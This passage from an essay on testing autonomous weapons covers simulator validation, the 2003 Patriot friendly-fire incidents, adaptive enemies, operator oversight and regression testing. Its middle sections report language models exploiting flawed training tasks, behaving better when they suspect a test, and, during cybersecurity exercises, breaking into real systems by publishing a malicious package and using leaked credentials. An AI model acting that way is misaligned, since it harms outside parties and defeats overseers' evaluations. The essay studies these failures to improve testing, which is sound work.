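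Later X-62A flights have tested more of what the early tests left to simulation. In the Have Remy flights, the AI directly commanded the control surfaces and engine thrust within set limits, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. By 2026, the Air Force was fitting the aircraft with other sensors in addition to an infrared one that finds and tracks other aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* describes plans to test in flight how software combines data from several sensors. These tests should give engineers data on the gap between simulated and real sensing, which caused the modular model car's failures. So far, the public evidence is much stronger for manoeuvring than for recognising targets.

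### The F-35's simulator

The F-35 programme relied on simulation because it needed to test the fighter against modern air defences that American ranges didn't have. The Joint Simulation Environment, the Navy's cockpit-simulator facility, could represent more of these threats and place them closer together. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, required 64 simulated missions before it would finish its evaluation. According to its annual report, these were the last 42% of the required mission trials, which implies a total of about 150.

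The trials took place three years late. Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing* reports that they were due to finish by September 2020. But the simulator first had to be validated against flight data. GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, developed tools to compare simulated and real measurements of the aircraft's sensors and of how it combines their data. In late 2022, DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reported that newly discovered faults and delays in validation still put the schedule at risk.

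The programme's executive committee accredited the simulator on September 1, 2023, "with limitations". By DOT&E's account of that year, 65 deficiencies remained, including some in the model of the F-35 itself, the surroundings and the enemy systems. DOT&E reviewed the measures that testers had taken to work around them and judged that the trials would be adequate. The pilots completed all 64 missions that month:

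| Type of simulated mission | Trials |
|---|---|
| Attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences | 31 |
| Defence against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Defence against enemy aircraft | 11 |

These trials could show how pilots and aircraft perform together against dense, modern defences, which no test range could, but they couldn't show much about rare failures. Even 64 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 4.6%, and only in the simulator. DOT&E put the results in a classified report in February 2024, so the public record doesn't show how closely the simulator matched the flights, or how much the 65 deficiencies mattered. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

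The accreditation also didn't carry over to later versions of the aircraft. According to DOT&E's next annual report, a new accreditation for the following round of software was planned for fiscal 2026, with simulated missions no earlier than the middle of that year. Live testing of the same software had stopped in February 2024 because the software was unstable, which left fewer flights for comparison. In a later report, DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had ordered only one further update of the simulated F-35 beyond the following year's release. Developers who retrain an autonomous weapon's software every few months would face the same problem much more often.

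The F-35's engineers could fly the real aircraft, record its behaviour and correct the simulated one. They had much less real data for checking the simulated enemy, because the programme had turned to simulation for threats that the test ranges couldn't provide.

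## Enemies, battlefield conditions and human operators

A simulated enemy is harder to correct than simulated weather, because a real enemy watches the weapon and adapts to it. Engineers who have modelled fog badly can measure real fog, and the weather doesn't respond to how well the weapon copes. But an opposing commander who learns that snow-covered buses fool the example munition can park some next to the tanks.

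This makes even a correctly measured failure rate unreliable. In the earlier example, the munition attacks a snow-covered bus under a low sun in only one flight in a million, because the scene is rare. If the enemy arranges that scene every winter morning, the rate on those mornings rises to one in 100. The enemy has reasons to do so, since a munition that hits a bus can't hit a tank, and the deaths discredit the army that launched it. Other enemy units can then copy the trick, as people copied the trick that beat the Go program KataGo.

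### When the enemy chooses the tactic

The table gives invented probabilities that the munition hits a real armoured vehicle in one search. The army can choose between two settings, and the enemy can choose among three tactics.

| Munition's setting | Enemy drives openly | Enemy uses camouflage nets | Enemy sets out decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at first sight | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Look again from a second angle | 70% | 40% | 60% |

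Suppose the testers assume that the enemy drives openly 60% of the time, uses nets 30% of the time and sets out decoys 10% of the time. Against that mix, the munition succeeds in 78% of searches if it attacks at first sight and in 60% if it looks again first, so the testers recommend attacking at first sight. An enemy who has seen a few attacks will then use decoys every time, and success falls to 30%. If the army switches the munition to looking again, the enemy goes back to nets, and the munition succeeds in 40% of searches.

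The army can do better by choosing the settings at random. If it sets a random third of its munitions to attack at first sight and the rest to look again, the munitions succeed in 50% of searches against nets or decoys and in 77% against an enemy who drives openly. No enemy tactic in the table reduces success below 50%, and no other way of choosing the settings guarantees more. A commander facing a capable enemy should therefore plan on 50% rather than 78%.

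Testers can calculate this guarantee without knowing how often the enemy will use each tactic, something they rarely know. But the guarantee covers only the tactics in the table. If the enemy starts hiding its tanks in barns and the munition then succeeds in 10% of searches at either setting, the guarantee is 10%.

### Where threat models come from and why they age

A threat model describes the enemy's equipment and tactics for the people who build the simulator. Analysts assemble it from recorded radar and jamming signals, captured equipment, satellite pictures, and the enemy's manuals and exercises, and fill the gaps with judgement. Almost all of this describes the past. Information about tanks can stay accurate for years because an army can't replace them quickly, but a software change can alter a jammer's behaviour overnight. The records also can't include the enemy's response to a new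 weapon it hasn't seen yet.

A threat model can also be too general. In 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules for recognising such missiles drew on many types from around the world, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The British board of inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

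In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) propose that testers move away from fixed lists of enemy tricks and measure how quickly an enemy can find a way to exploit the weapon and how quickly its makers can counter that. Suppose the munition succeeds in 78% of searches for six weeks, until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and in 30% after that. If this cycle repeats, the munition averages 48% when its makers take ten weeks to restore its performance and 62% when they take three. Faster repairs could therefore raise average success more than a modest improvement in the original software, although engineers would have to test each repair too.

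Testers can also let people play the enemy. In the Mojave Desert, the US Army's resident opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, is free to improvise. *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, a Sky News Arabia report based on a Wall Street Journal article, describes how an American unit there played China's army in July 2026. Such opponents can surprise a weapon's operators in ways that a script can't, but they still imitate an enemy as their own side understands it.

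### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led its study of the human causes of the shootdowns. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit by mistake. The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed this in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

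During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently all successfully. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The Patriot crew fired on the Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. Its flight path fitted the computer's broad description of an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one heading straight for them. Patriot had also sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because of a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had little information about other aircraft in the area.

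The US investigation concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that they had followed the rules but listed the rules among the causes. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The board estimated that about a minute was available, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, perhaps counting from a later moment.

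After this, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before any shot. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, so the safeguard commanders had added in the field had created a new way to fire by mistake. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

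Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. People who rely on similar equipment and training can easily make the same mistake, so agreement among three sites may not be strong confirmation.

Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption. Training had made operators less likely to compensate. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that attributed a decline in crews' ability to keep track of all the aircraft around them to 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

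The shootdowns were also extremely rare as a share of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 such flights during the 30 days of the war. The two losses amounted to about one in 20,500 flights, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements because there were so few real missiles. If testers had flown 100 friendly aircraft past Patriot units with that failure rate per flight, they would have had a 99.5% chance of seeing no shootdown. A test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft could have made the system look almost perfect.

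Programmers wrote Patriot's classification rules, so the case shows less about components trained on data. The British board could identify the criteria that were too broad, and engineers could tighten them, which isn't possible with a trained network. The case is better evidence about operators and test design, because a crew can also trust a learned classifier too much, and rare errors add up across thousands of harmless objects with either kind of software.

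Removing the automatic mode wouldn't have eliminated the danger either. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two friendly jets, hitting one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's information centre couldn't help improve it.

### Jamming and decoys in Ukraine

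Some drones in Ukraine can finish an attack on their own, but one that can fly through jamming may still attack a plywood decoy tank. Jamming disrupts a drone's communication link and satellite navigation, so testers need an accurate model of radio signals to simulate it. They also need accurate images to test whether decoys fool the drone's recognition software.

Reports from the front seldom separate these causes, and a hit rate means little without that separation. Suppose troops launch 100 drones. Jamming stops 40 before they reach the target area, and ten break down. Of the 50 that arrive, 35 lock on to a real vehicle and 25 hit it, while five others hit decoys. The maker could truthfully report a hit rate of 25% of launches, 50% of arrivals or 71% of correct locks. If the crews mistake the decoys for vehicles on video, the reported share of launches that hit rises to 30%. Only the results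 after arrival are of much use in judging the recognition software.

Armies have good reason to keep such counts secret, because the enemy could use them to learn which countermeasures work. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on makers' claims and soldiers' accounts, which can differ widely. *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* describes how Altius loitering drones, made by the American company Anduril, crashed and missed their targets when front-line soldiers in Ukraine's security service used them. This is a serious finding about the weapon as a whole, but it doesn't measure how well the drone recognises objects, because a crash could come from jamming, the navigation software or an engine.

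### American field trials

The same article lists several failures in American tests in 2025. More than a dozen drone boats failed during a Navy exercise off California in May, and sailors warned of safety violations and a risk to life. In the summer, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Anduril's uncrewed jet fighter, Fury, during a ground test. In August, a test of Anduril's counter-drone system, Anvil, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril regards such setbacks as a normal part of developing weapons.

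The engine problem is unrelated to whether Fury makes good decisions. The boat failures are more worrying, because so many in one exercise suggest a common cause. That could be the control software, but a radio fault or a setup mistake could also have stopped the boats together.

A larger trial, Project Convergence, ran at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert from July 20 to July 29, 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's report, reports 9,700 troops and a temperature of about 43°C. The Army invited journalists to see an "AI-enabled battlefield", but much of what they saw was overheated equipment. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over the antennas.

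Together, this account and DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), whose reporter spent four days there, give a fairly clear picture of what went wrong with the drones.

| What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone had to land, especially after hovering | Heat |
| A drone from Theiss took ten minutes to launch after a long wait for its battery | Battery, training or a communications part |
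| Drones lost contact behind ridges | Radio link |
| The video feed broke up until operators flew higher | Jamming by the opposing force |
| Gusts threatened to push drones into hillsides | Wind |
| Five drones flying as a swarm had to turn back | Helicopters carrying senior officers entered the airspace |

None of these was a wrong decision by targeting software, which had little chance to make one in this trial. According to 凤凰网科技, soldiers flew for at most half the drones' endurance, without full autonomy or any AI assistance. DefenseScoop did report some automation, including automatic target tracking and software that let one operator fly three drones, but people identified the targets. The trial therefore provides good evidence about heat, batteries and radios, but almost none about target selection.

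The makers disputed or qualified several of the complaints. Anduril acknowledged that the Bolt-M overheated and said it was speeding up hardware and software changes. It had already tested the drone in hot and cold conditions, which shows that a factor such as temperature can be tested and still cause trouble when strong sun, dust and long hovering combine. Theiss said that its drones normally launch within three minutes, that most soldiers' feedback was positive and that the drones at Fort Irwin were more than three years old. Teledyne, whose drone one soldier described as slow to set up and respond, questioned that account and said it had had very little time to train the operators.

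The Army kept company staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone. This made the trial more realistic but an operator's mistake harder to tell from a malfunction. Evaluators can partly solve this problem by comparing soldiers' reports with recordings from the equipment, as the Army's test command did for the command network, its main interest.

These mundane failures still matter for autonomous weapons. Heat can slow the processor, which can delay a decision to break off an attack. Losing the radio link is less of a problem for a munition that can attack without one, but its operator can no longer stop it. A munition that lost its link behind one of Fort Irwin's ridges could finish its mission without anyone monitoring it.

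### Operators in simulated tests

Suppose the example munition begins a wrongful attack in 10 of every 1,000 searches, and its operator can call off the attack. To meet the limit of one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches, the operator has to stop at least 90% of these attacks. An operator who stops 95% in the simulator lowers the rate to 0.5 per 1,000. If the same operator stops only 70% in war, the rate is three per 1,000, and the munition exceeds the limit even though its software hasn't changed.

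At 30 metres a second, a munition that begins its dive 450 metres from the target hits it after 15 seconds. If the operator needs nine seconds to notice and understand a problem and four more to decide and send the command, only two seconds remain. An operator who spends three of the 15 seconds watching another munition will be too late. Tests in which each operator has only one munition to watch, or has no other tasks, would not show this delay.

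These delays are invented, but research on automation gives good reason to expect people to intervene slowly. Hawley reports considerable evidence that people supervising an automatic system take longer than people controlling it to notice an abnormal situation and to take the right action. The general who asked for the Patriot study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Research has also found that people supervising an automatic system rely on it too much, which makes them monitor it less carefully and accept its recommendations too readily.

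The boredom of a long watch is hard to reproduce in a test. To show with 95% confidence that operators stop at least 90% of wrongful attacks, testers need to see them stop 29 out of 29. If the munition begins a wrongful attack in one of every 100 searches, and each search lasts 20 minutes, this takes about 2,900 searches, or 970 hours of watching. Testers could stage a wrongful attack in every fifth search and finish in about 48 hours, but the operators would soon learn to expect them.

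Weights can correct for oversampled scenarios in a software test, but not for the way frequent errors change a human operator's behavior. Unlike a fixed network, a person who has just seen three errors looks harder for the fourth. Testers therefore have to include some long, uneventful shifts, even though these produce little data per hour.

Volunteers also know that nobody will die. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them and that waiting might kill them. In a simulator, a crew loses nothing by waiting, so it may wait longer and avoid a mistake that it would make in war. The bias can also go the other way, if volunteers approve a doubtful attack because nobody is in the simulated bus. Since testers don't know which way the bias goes, they can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated result.

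Operators can also trust a weapon too little. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of the Pentagon's operational test office, warn in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that without rigorous testing, people may either rely on AI that doesn't work or distrust AI that does. An operator who calls off every attack would stop all the wrongful ones, so testers should also count the correct attacks that operators stop.

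A test of new Patriot software a few years after the shootdowns had a more basic problem. Hawley reports that the crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common, but because the crews were poorly prepared, it was hard to judge how much the new software had helped. Testers also relied heavily on questionnaires, which are a weak substitute for measuring what crews do because operators who are new to a system may not know what they have missed.

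More realistic tests would use ordinary, properly trained soldiers, give them their usual other duties, and leave them uncertain about when anything will go wrong. The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with surprises they haven't been briefed on. These measures should reduce the difference between simulated and real behaviour, but they can't reproduce the fear of being killed or responsibility for a real death.

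### Learning from combat

Many officials and companies would reply that no test can anticipate all this, so an army should field the weapon, watch what happens and update it quickly. They have a strong case where enemies adapt within weeks, because a year of testing against last year's jammer may be less useful than a month of data from the front. Schmidt and Guertin note that the Navy has shown it can update combat software during a deployment, and the Army's test command told DefenseScoop that companies were fixing software problems between exercises.

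The drawback is that the first failures happen in use. Suppose an army makes 200 searches a day with the munition and one in 100 ends in a wrongful attack, which makes two a day. If troops learn of only half of these attacks and engineers need three reports to recognise a pattern, about six will have happened by the time they recognise it. If the army keeps using the munition during the ten days engineers need to correct and test it, there will be about 20 more.

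Crews also get better feedback from combat about some faults than about others. They usually notice when a drone crashes or loses its link, and they want the problem fixed. They may never learn that a munition out of radio contact hit a bus. Frequent updates are therefore likely to improve a weapon's ability to get through jamming sooner than its ability to spare civilians.

Stopping the weapon limits the harm but leaves troops without it. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force allowed units to fire only with its specific permission, which often can't come in time to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction harmed no one.

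Feedback also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the Army had many warnings about Patriot. Reports described near misses involving friendly aircraft in 1991, training exercises repeatedly showed that the radio queries worked poorly, and Hawley described the risks in an unpublished paper in 1992. In 2017, 14 years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

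## When the fielded system differs from the tested one

Each quick update in response to combat gives troops a version of the weapon that nobody has fully tested. Even without an update, a weapon can behave differently in the field than it did in tests if it has learned to exploit the simulator's errors or responds to features that only tests contain.

### Training that rewards the simulator's errors

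Software that learns by trial and error in a simulator gets a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This happens whether the high score comes from a good tactic or from a mistake in the simulator. If the simulator overstates the example munition's lift in steep turns, training will favour steep turns, and a real munition that turns the same way may hit the ground.

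More training can widen the gap between simulated and real success rates. Suppose training compares 1,000 tactics, each of which would succeed in 60% of real searches, and the simulator's errors typically shift a tactic's apparent success rate by 5 percentage points in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking tactic will appear to succeed about 76% of the time. With a million tactics, the best-looking one will appear to succeed about 84% of the time, though its real success rate is still 60%. In practice, tactics also differ in quality, so training usually finds some real improvement along with the false one.

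Further tests in the same simulator will keep giving a success rate of 76%, because new random seeds change the gusts and traffic but not the faulty lift equation. An independent simulator has errors too, but training hasn't selected the tactic to benefit from them, so on average it would show a success rate of 60%. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second would show about 68%, which is a weaker warning. The second simulator also gradually loses its independence if developers keep revising the software until it passes there.

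*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from the 1990s in which the software engineer Robert Feldt used a program that repeatedly varies and selects solutions to design a controller for braking aircraft with a cable as they land. The scoring penalised large forces on the aircraft. Some controllers applied a force so large that the simulator couldn't store the number and recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. Repeating the test would have given the same score, but a simulator that could store larger numbers would have exposed the fault.

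Language models exploit flaws in their training tasks too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives examples in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Some training tasks on simulated websites could not be solved because they contained mistakes, and the models tried to finish them anyway, for instance by guessing large numbers of passwords or making up data. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Claude Mythos 5 called reckless or dishonest actions acceptable because it was in a simulation. Such habits can carry over to other tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of another model on tasks that rewarded cheating, and that version later reproduced parts of a real cyberattack in a test, which none of the ordinary models did.

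There is no evidence that the events in the best-known story about a weapon exploiting its scoring rule ever happened, even in a simulator. According to PolitiFact, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a London conference in May 2023. In it, a simulated drone had been trained to prioritize destroying missile sites, so it killed the operator who sometimes forbade an attack. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the orders. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton later admitted he had misspoken and called the story a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force said it had never run such a simulation. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and a badly written scoring rule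 could reward the wrong act.

### Responding to signs of a test

A system can pass a test by behaving well only when it detects that it is being tested. This doesn't require AI. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests from cues such as steering movements, and to reduce their emissions only during those tests.

A learned component could pick up such a cue without anyone intending it. If the munition were trained only on simulated scenes to spare civilian vehicles, whether it spared them might depend on the unnaturally sharp edges of simulated images. It would then spare buses in every simulated test but might attack them in war.

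In 2025 and 2026, several developers of large language models reported that their models sometimes wrote, in their reasoning before acting, that they were probably being tested. Some models behaved better when they wrote this. Anthropic warns that this could make audits harder as models become more capable. None of this evidence shows a weapon recognising a test.

Weapons testers can look for the problem by training a simple program to sort recordings into live and simulated ones. If it succeeds, the recordings contain cues that the weapon's software could also use. The testers can then add or remove those cues in a scene and check whether the weapon acts differently.

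### When language models attacked real systems during tests

A system can also treat the real world as a test. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

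In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then entered a security company's database using login details that one of those systems had leaked.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the three incidents then known as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. The September assessment revised this after several experiments with Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only 1% during the incident.

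The researchers also went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to publish the package, changed the evidence it saw and reran it from there. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before. A message stating outright that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Testers who relied on what the model wrote about its surroundings would therefore have misjudged what it would do.

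Belief in a simulation doesn't explain every incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional one. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems fell from about 69% to 23%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

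Anthropic then recreated the conditions in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every run with such an action, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. The automated tester was also trying to provoke harmful behaviour, so these percentages don't predict how often the models would attack real systems.

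The clearest lesson for weapons testers is to remove warheads and disconnect live links in any exercise that mixes real and simulated parts, because telling the software that its targets are simulated may not prevent harm. The incidents also suggest that extensive training in simulation could make some systems more likely to treat real evidence as simulated, a possibility that Anthropic raises about its own models. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this severe, partly because they had never included an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

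The incidents don't show that a weapon would make the same mistake, or how often it would. The models had instructions to carry out a cyberattack, worked for between 10 and 34 hours, and ran without the public versions' safeguards. The example munition's recognition network labels images and doesn't reason about whether a scene is real. The evidence is more relevant to language-model agents in military headquarters. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) mentions one example, Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence and present options to commanders.

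### Testing after an update

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems quotes Directive 3000.09, which requires testers to check, after the first operational tests, that later changes haven't weakened critical safety features. They must use automated tools such as simulation where feasible. A new operating state, such as a mode in which the weapon circles and waits, may need its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

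Testers can repeat the munition's 2,995 simulated searches in about ten hours, but 30 live searches take three weeks. An army that released new software every two weeks would replace each version before its live trials were finished. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the lifecycle paradox. Armies buy equipment over decades, but the AI models in it may need updates within hours. The paper proposes a demonstration, between 2027 and 2029, of incremental certification, which approves changes step by step.

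Rerunning the scenes a system failed catches old faults that return, but it isn't enough. If engineers retrain the munition on 40 scenes in which it attacked a bus, it may pass those 40 and still attack buses in other scenes. Testers also need new scenes with buses and a new random sample of all situations.

Testers also need to allow for chance. Suppose the old version made five wrongful attacks in 10,000 searches and the new one makes nine in another 10,000. If the two were equally good, the new version would do at least this badly about 21% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, from five to ten per 10,000, testers would need about 37,000 searches with each version, which would take about five days per version with 100 copies. Richard and colleagues recommend that regression tests of systems whose behaviour varies allow for that variation instead of requiring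 identical results.

### Deciding which old results still count

An old result still counts if nothing it depended on has changed. For the example munition, testers might apply this rule as follows.

| Change | Results that probably still count | Results to obtain again |
|---|---|---|
| New program for drawing the search area | Recognition and flight | Behaviour at the area's boundary |
| Retrained recognition network | Flight and boundary | Recognition and wrongful attacks |
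| Same network, compressed for a smaller processor | Flight and boundary | Recognition, wrongful attacks and timing |
| New camera | Flight, if weight and shape are the same | Recognition, wrongful attacks and validation of the simulated camera |

The guidebook recommends keeping safety-critical code separate from the rest, so that a change to less important code needs only limited testing. Engineers could then change how the munition records its battery level without repeating the recognition tests, as long as the new code can't delay the recognition software. Separation doesn't help within a neural network, because retraining can change all its parameters at once.

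Compressing a network can change how it labels some objects, even though it keeps its structure and most of its accuracy. A common method stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which shrinks a network with 100 million parameters from 400 megabytes to 100. The rounding slightly changes the network's outputs, so an object that was just on the tractor side of the boundary may be labeled a tank. If the compressed network gives the same label as the original for 99.5% of objects, and the munition passes 40 objects in a search, at least one label will differ in almost one search in five. As with separately trained networks, the two versions can be equally accurate on average and still label some objects differently, so testers need to test the compressed version that troops will receive.

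### Learning and memory in service

Some systems can keep learning after delivery. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that test results for such a system describe it only as it was when tested. In its example, a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might also keep it off safe brown ground. A system can also lose what it learned about rare but important situations while it adapts to common ones. If 1,000 drones learn separately, they become 1,000 different systems, and testing one provides less information about the others.

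An army can avoid this by forbidding learning in the field. Engineers would collect recordings, retrain the software centrally and test it before release. The software would adapt more slowly, however, and according to the guidebook, a trustworthy system that learns in service could have a significant advantage over a static one.

A system with memory can change even if its parameters stay fixed. Richard and colleagues describe an imagined system that maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations, and the next officer can't tell them apart. The software version hasn't changed, so normal procedures don't require new tests. Clearing the memory would restore the tested state but remove the continuity that makes the system useful.

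One proposed remedy is a frozen reference twin, a copy of the system exactly as officials approved it. Testers regularly give a sample of real inputs to both the twin and the fielded system. Suppose the two disagree on 60 of 1,000 inputs, while two runs of the twin disagree with each other on only 20. The extra 40 or so disagreements probably come from what the fielded system has accumulated since approval. Testers can then change individual memories and rerun the inputs to see which memories matter.

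Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices but acknowledge that many of the newer methods have not been validated for military command. The problem also varies between weapons. A munition that destroys itself on its first attack has little time to accumulate memories, but the software that chooses where to send it may run for months.

### Evidence with an expiry date

If evidence can become outdated without a declared change, someone has to decide in advance when to stop relying on it. Richard and colleagues recommend setting expiry conditions and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the example munition, the recognition results might expire after any of these events:

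- engineers change the network, the camera or the processor
- the enemy fields a new vehicle or decoy
- commanders want to use the munition in terrain or weather that the tests left out
- checks in service show more false locks than the tests predicted
- a fixed period passes

The fixed period guards against changes that nobody notices. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that something makes the old results misleading. The chance that they still hold is 81% after two months and 53% after six. To keep that chance above 80%, an army would have to renew the results every two months. The 10% is a guess, but writing it down lets people challenge it and revise it as they learn how often results become outdated.

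Troops can change how they use a weapon even when the weapon stays the same. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later developed ways to use against moving vehicles. People adapted the tactics and guided the bomb. An autonomous weapon would have to handle the new task itself, so testers would need to examine its decisions again.

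Once the evidence expires, commanders need new evidence, tighter limits on use or an explicit decision to accept the risk, although the weapon hasn't necessarily become unsafe. In war, they will be under pressure to keep using a weapon that seems to work, and testers may not have the money or authority to renew the evidence in time. According to the guidebook, contracts can make continuous testing difficult, and current policy doesn't always support it.

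## Combining simulation with other evidence

No single kind of evidence can show that the example munition is acceptable. Engineers can run many simulations, but these may be unrealistic. Live trials are realistic but few, and results from both can go out of date. Engineers combine the two in an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

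The claim states what must be true of the weapon and in which conditions. The evidence is whatever testers have observed or proved that bears on the claim. The argument explains why results from test conditions are informative about the weapon in service. Richard and colleagues focus mainly on the argument, because a programme can have a clear claim and plenty of results without anyone having examined whether the results support the claim.

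Assurance cases grew out of safety engineering. Rushby (2009) argues in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* that certification standards work well in conservative fields, where they can draw on long experience, but probably less well where technology changes faster than the standards. An assurance case, which makes an explicit argument about the particular system, is a plausible alternative. It takes a lot of work, though, and according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, cases for complex systems can become hard to manage.

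### A short case for the example munition

Suppose the army claims that the munition makes fewer than one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches over open farmland, in daylight and clear, dry weather. The claim holds only if everything in the left-hand column is true.

| What must be true | Main evidence | What simulation adds |
|---|---|---|
| The munition stays inside its search area | Proof about the boundary code, flight tests | Checks in strong wind and with faulty navigation |
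| It makes very few wrongful attacks in simulated scenes | Thousands of simulated searches | Nearly everything |
| It doesn't make many more errors in real scenes | Live flights over staged scenes | Only the predictions to check |
| The scenarios match actual use | Recordings and intelligence reports | Nothing |
| Crews launch it only in the permitted conditions | Exercises with ordinary crews | Something, if real crews take part |
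| Troops have the version that was tested | Software and hardware records | Nothing |

Combining the second and third rows requires an argument. In the earlier example, the munition made one wrongful attack in 10,000 simulated searches over farmland, which rules out rates above 0.47 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. Suppose that in 30 live searches it mislabels 36 objects, when the simulator predicted 24. With 95% confidence, it mislabels real objects at most about twice as often as simulated ones. If wrongful attacks increase in the same proportion, the real rate is at most 0.95 per 1,000, just inside the limit. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is only about 90%.

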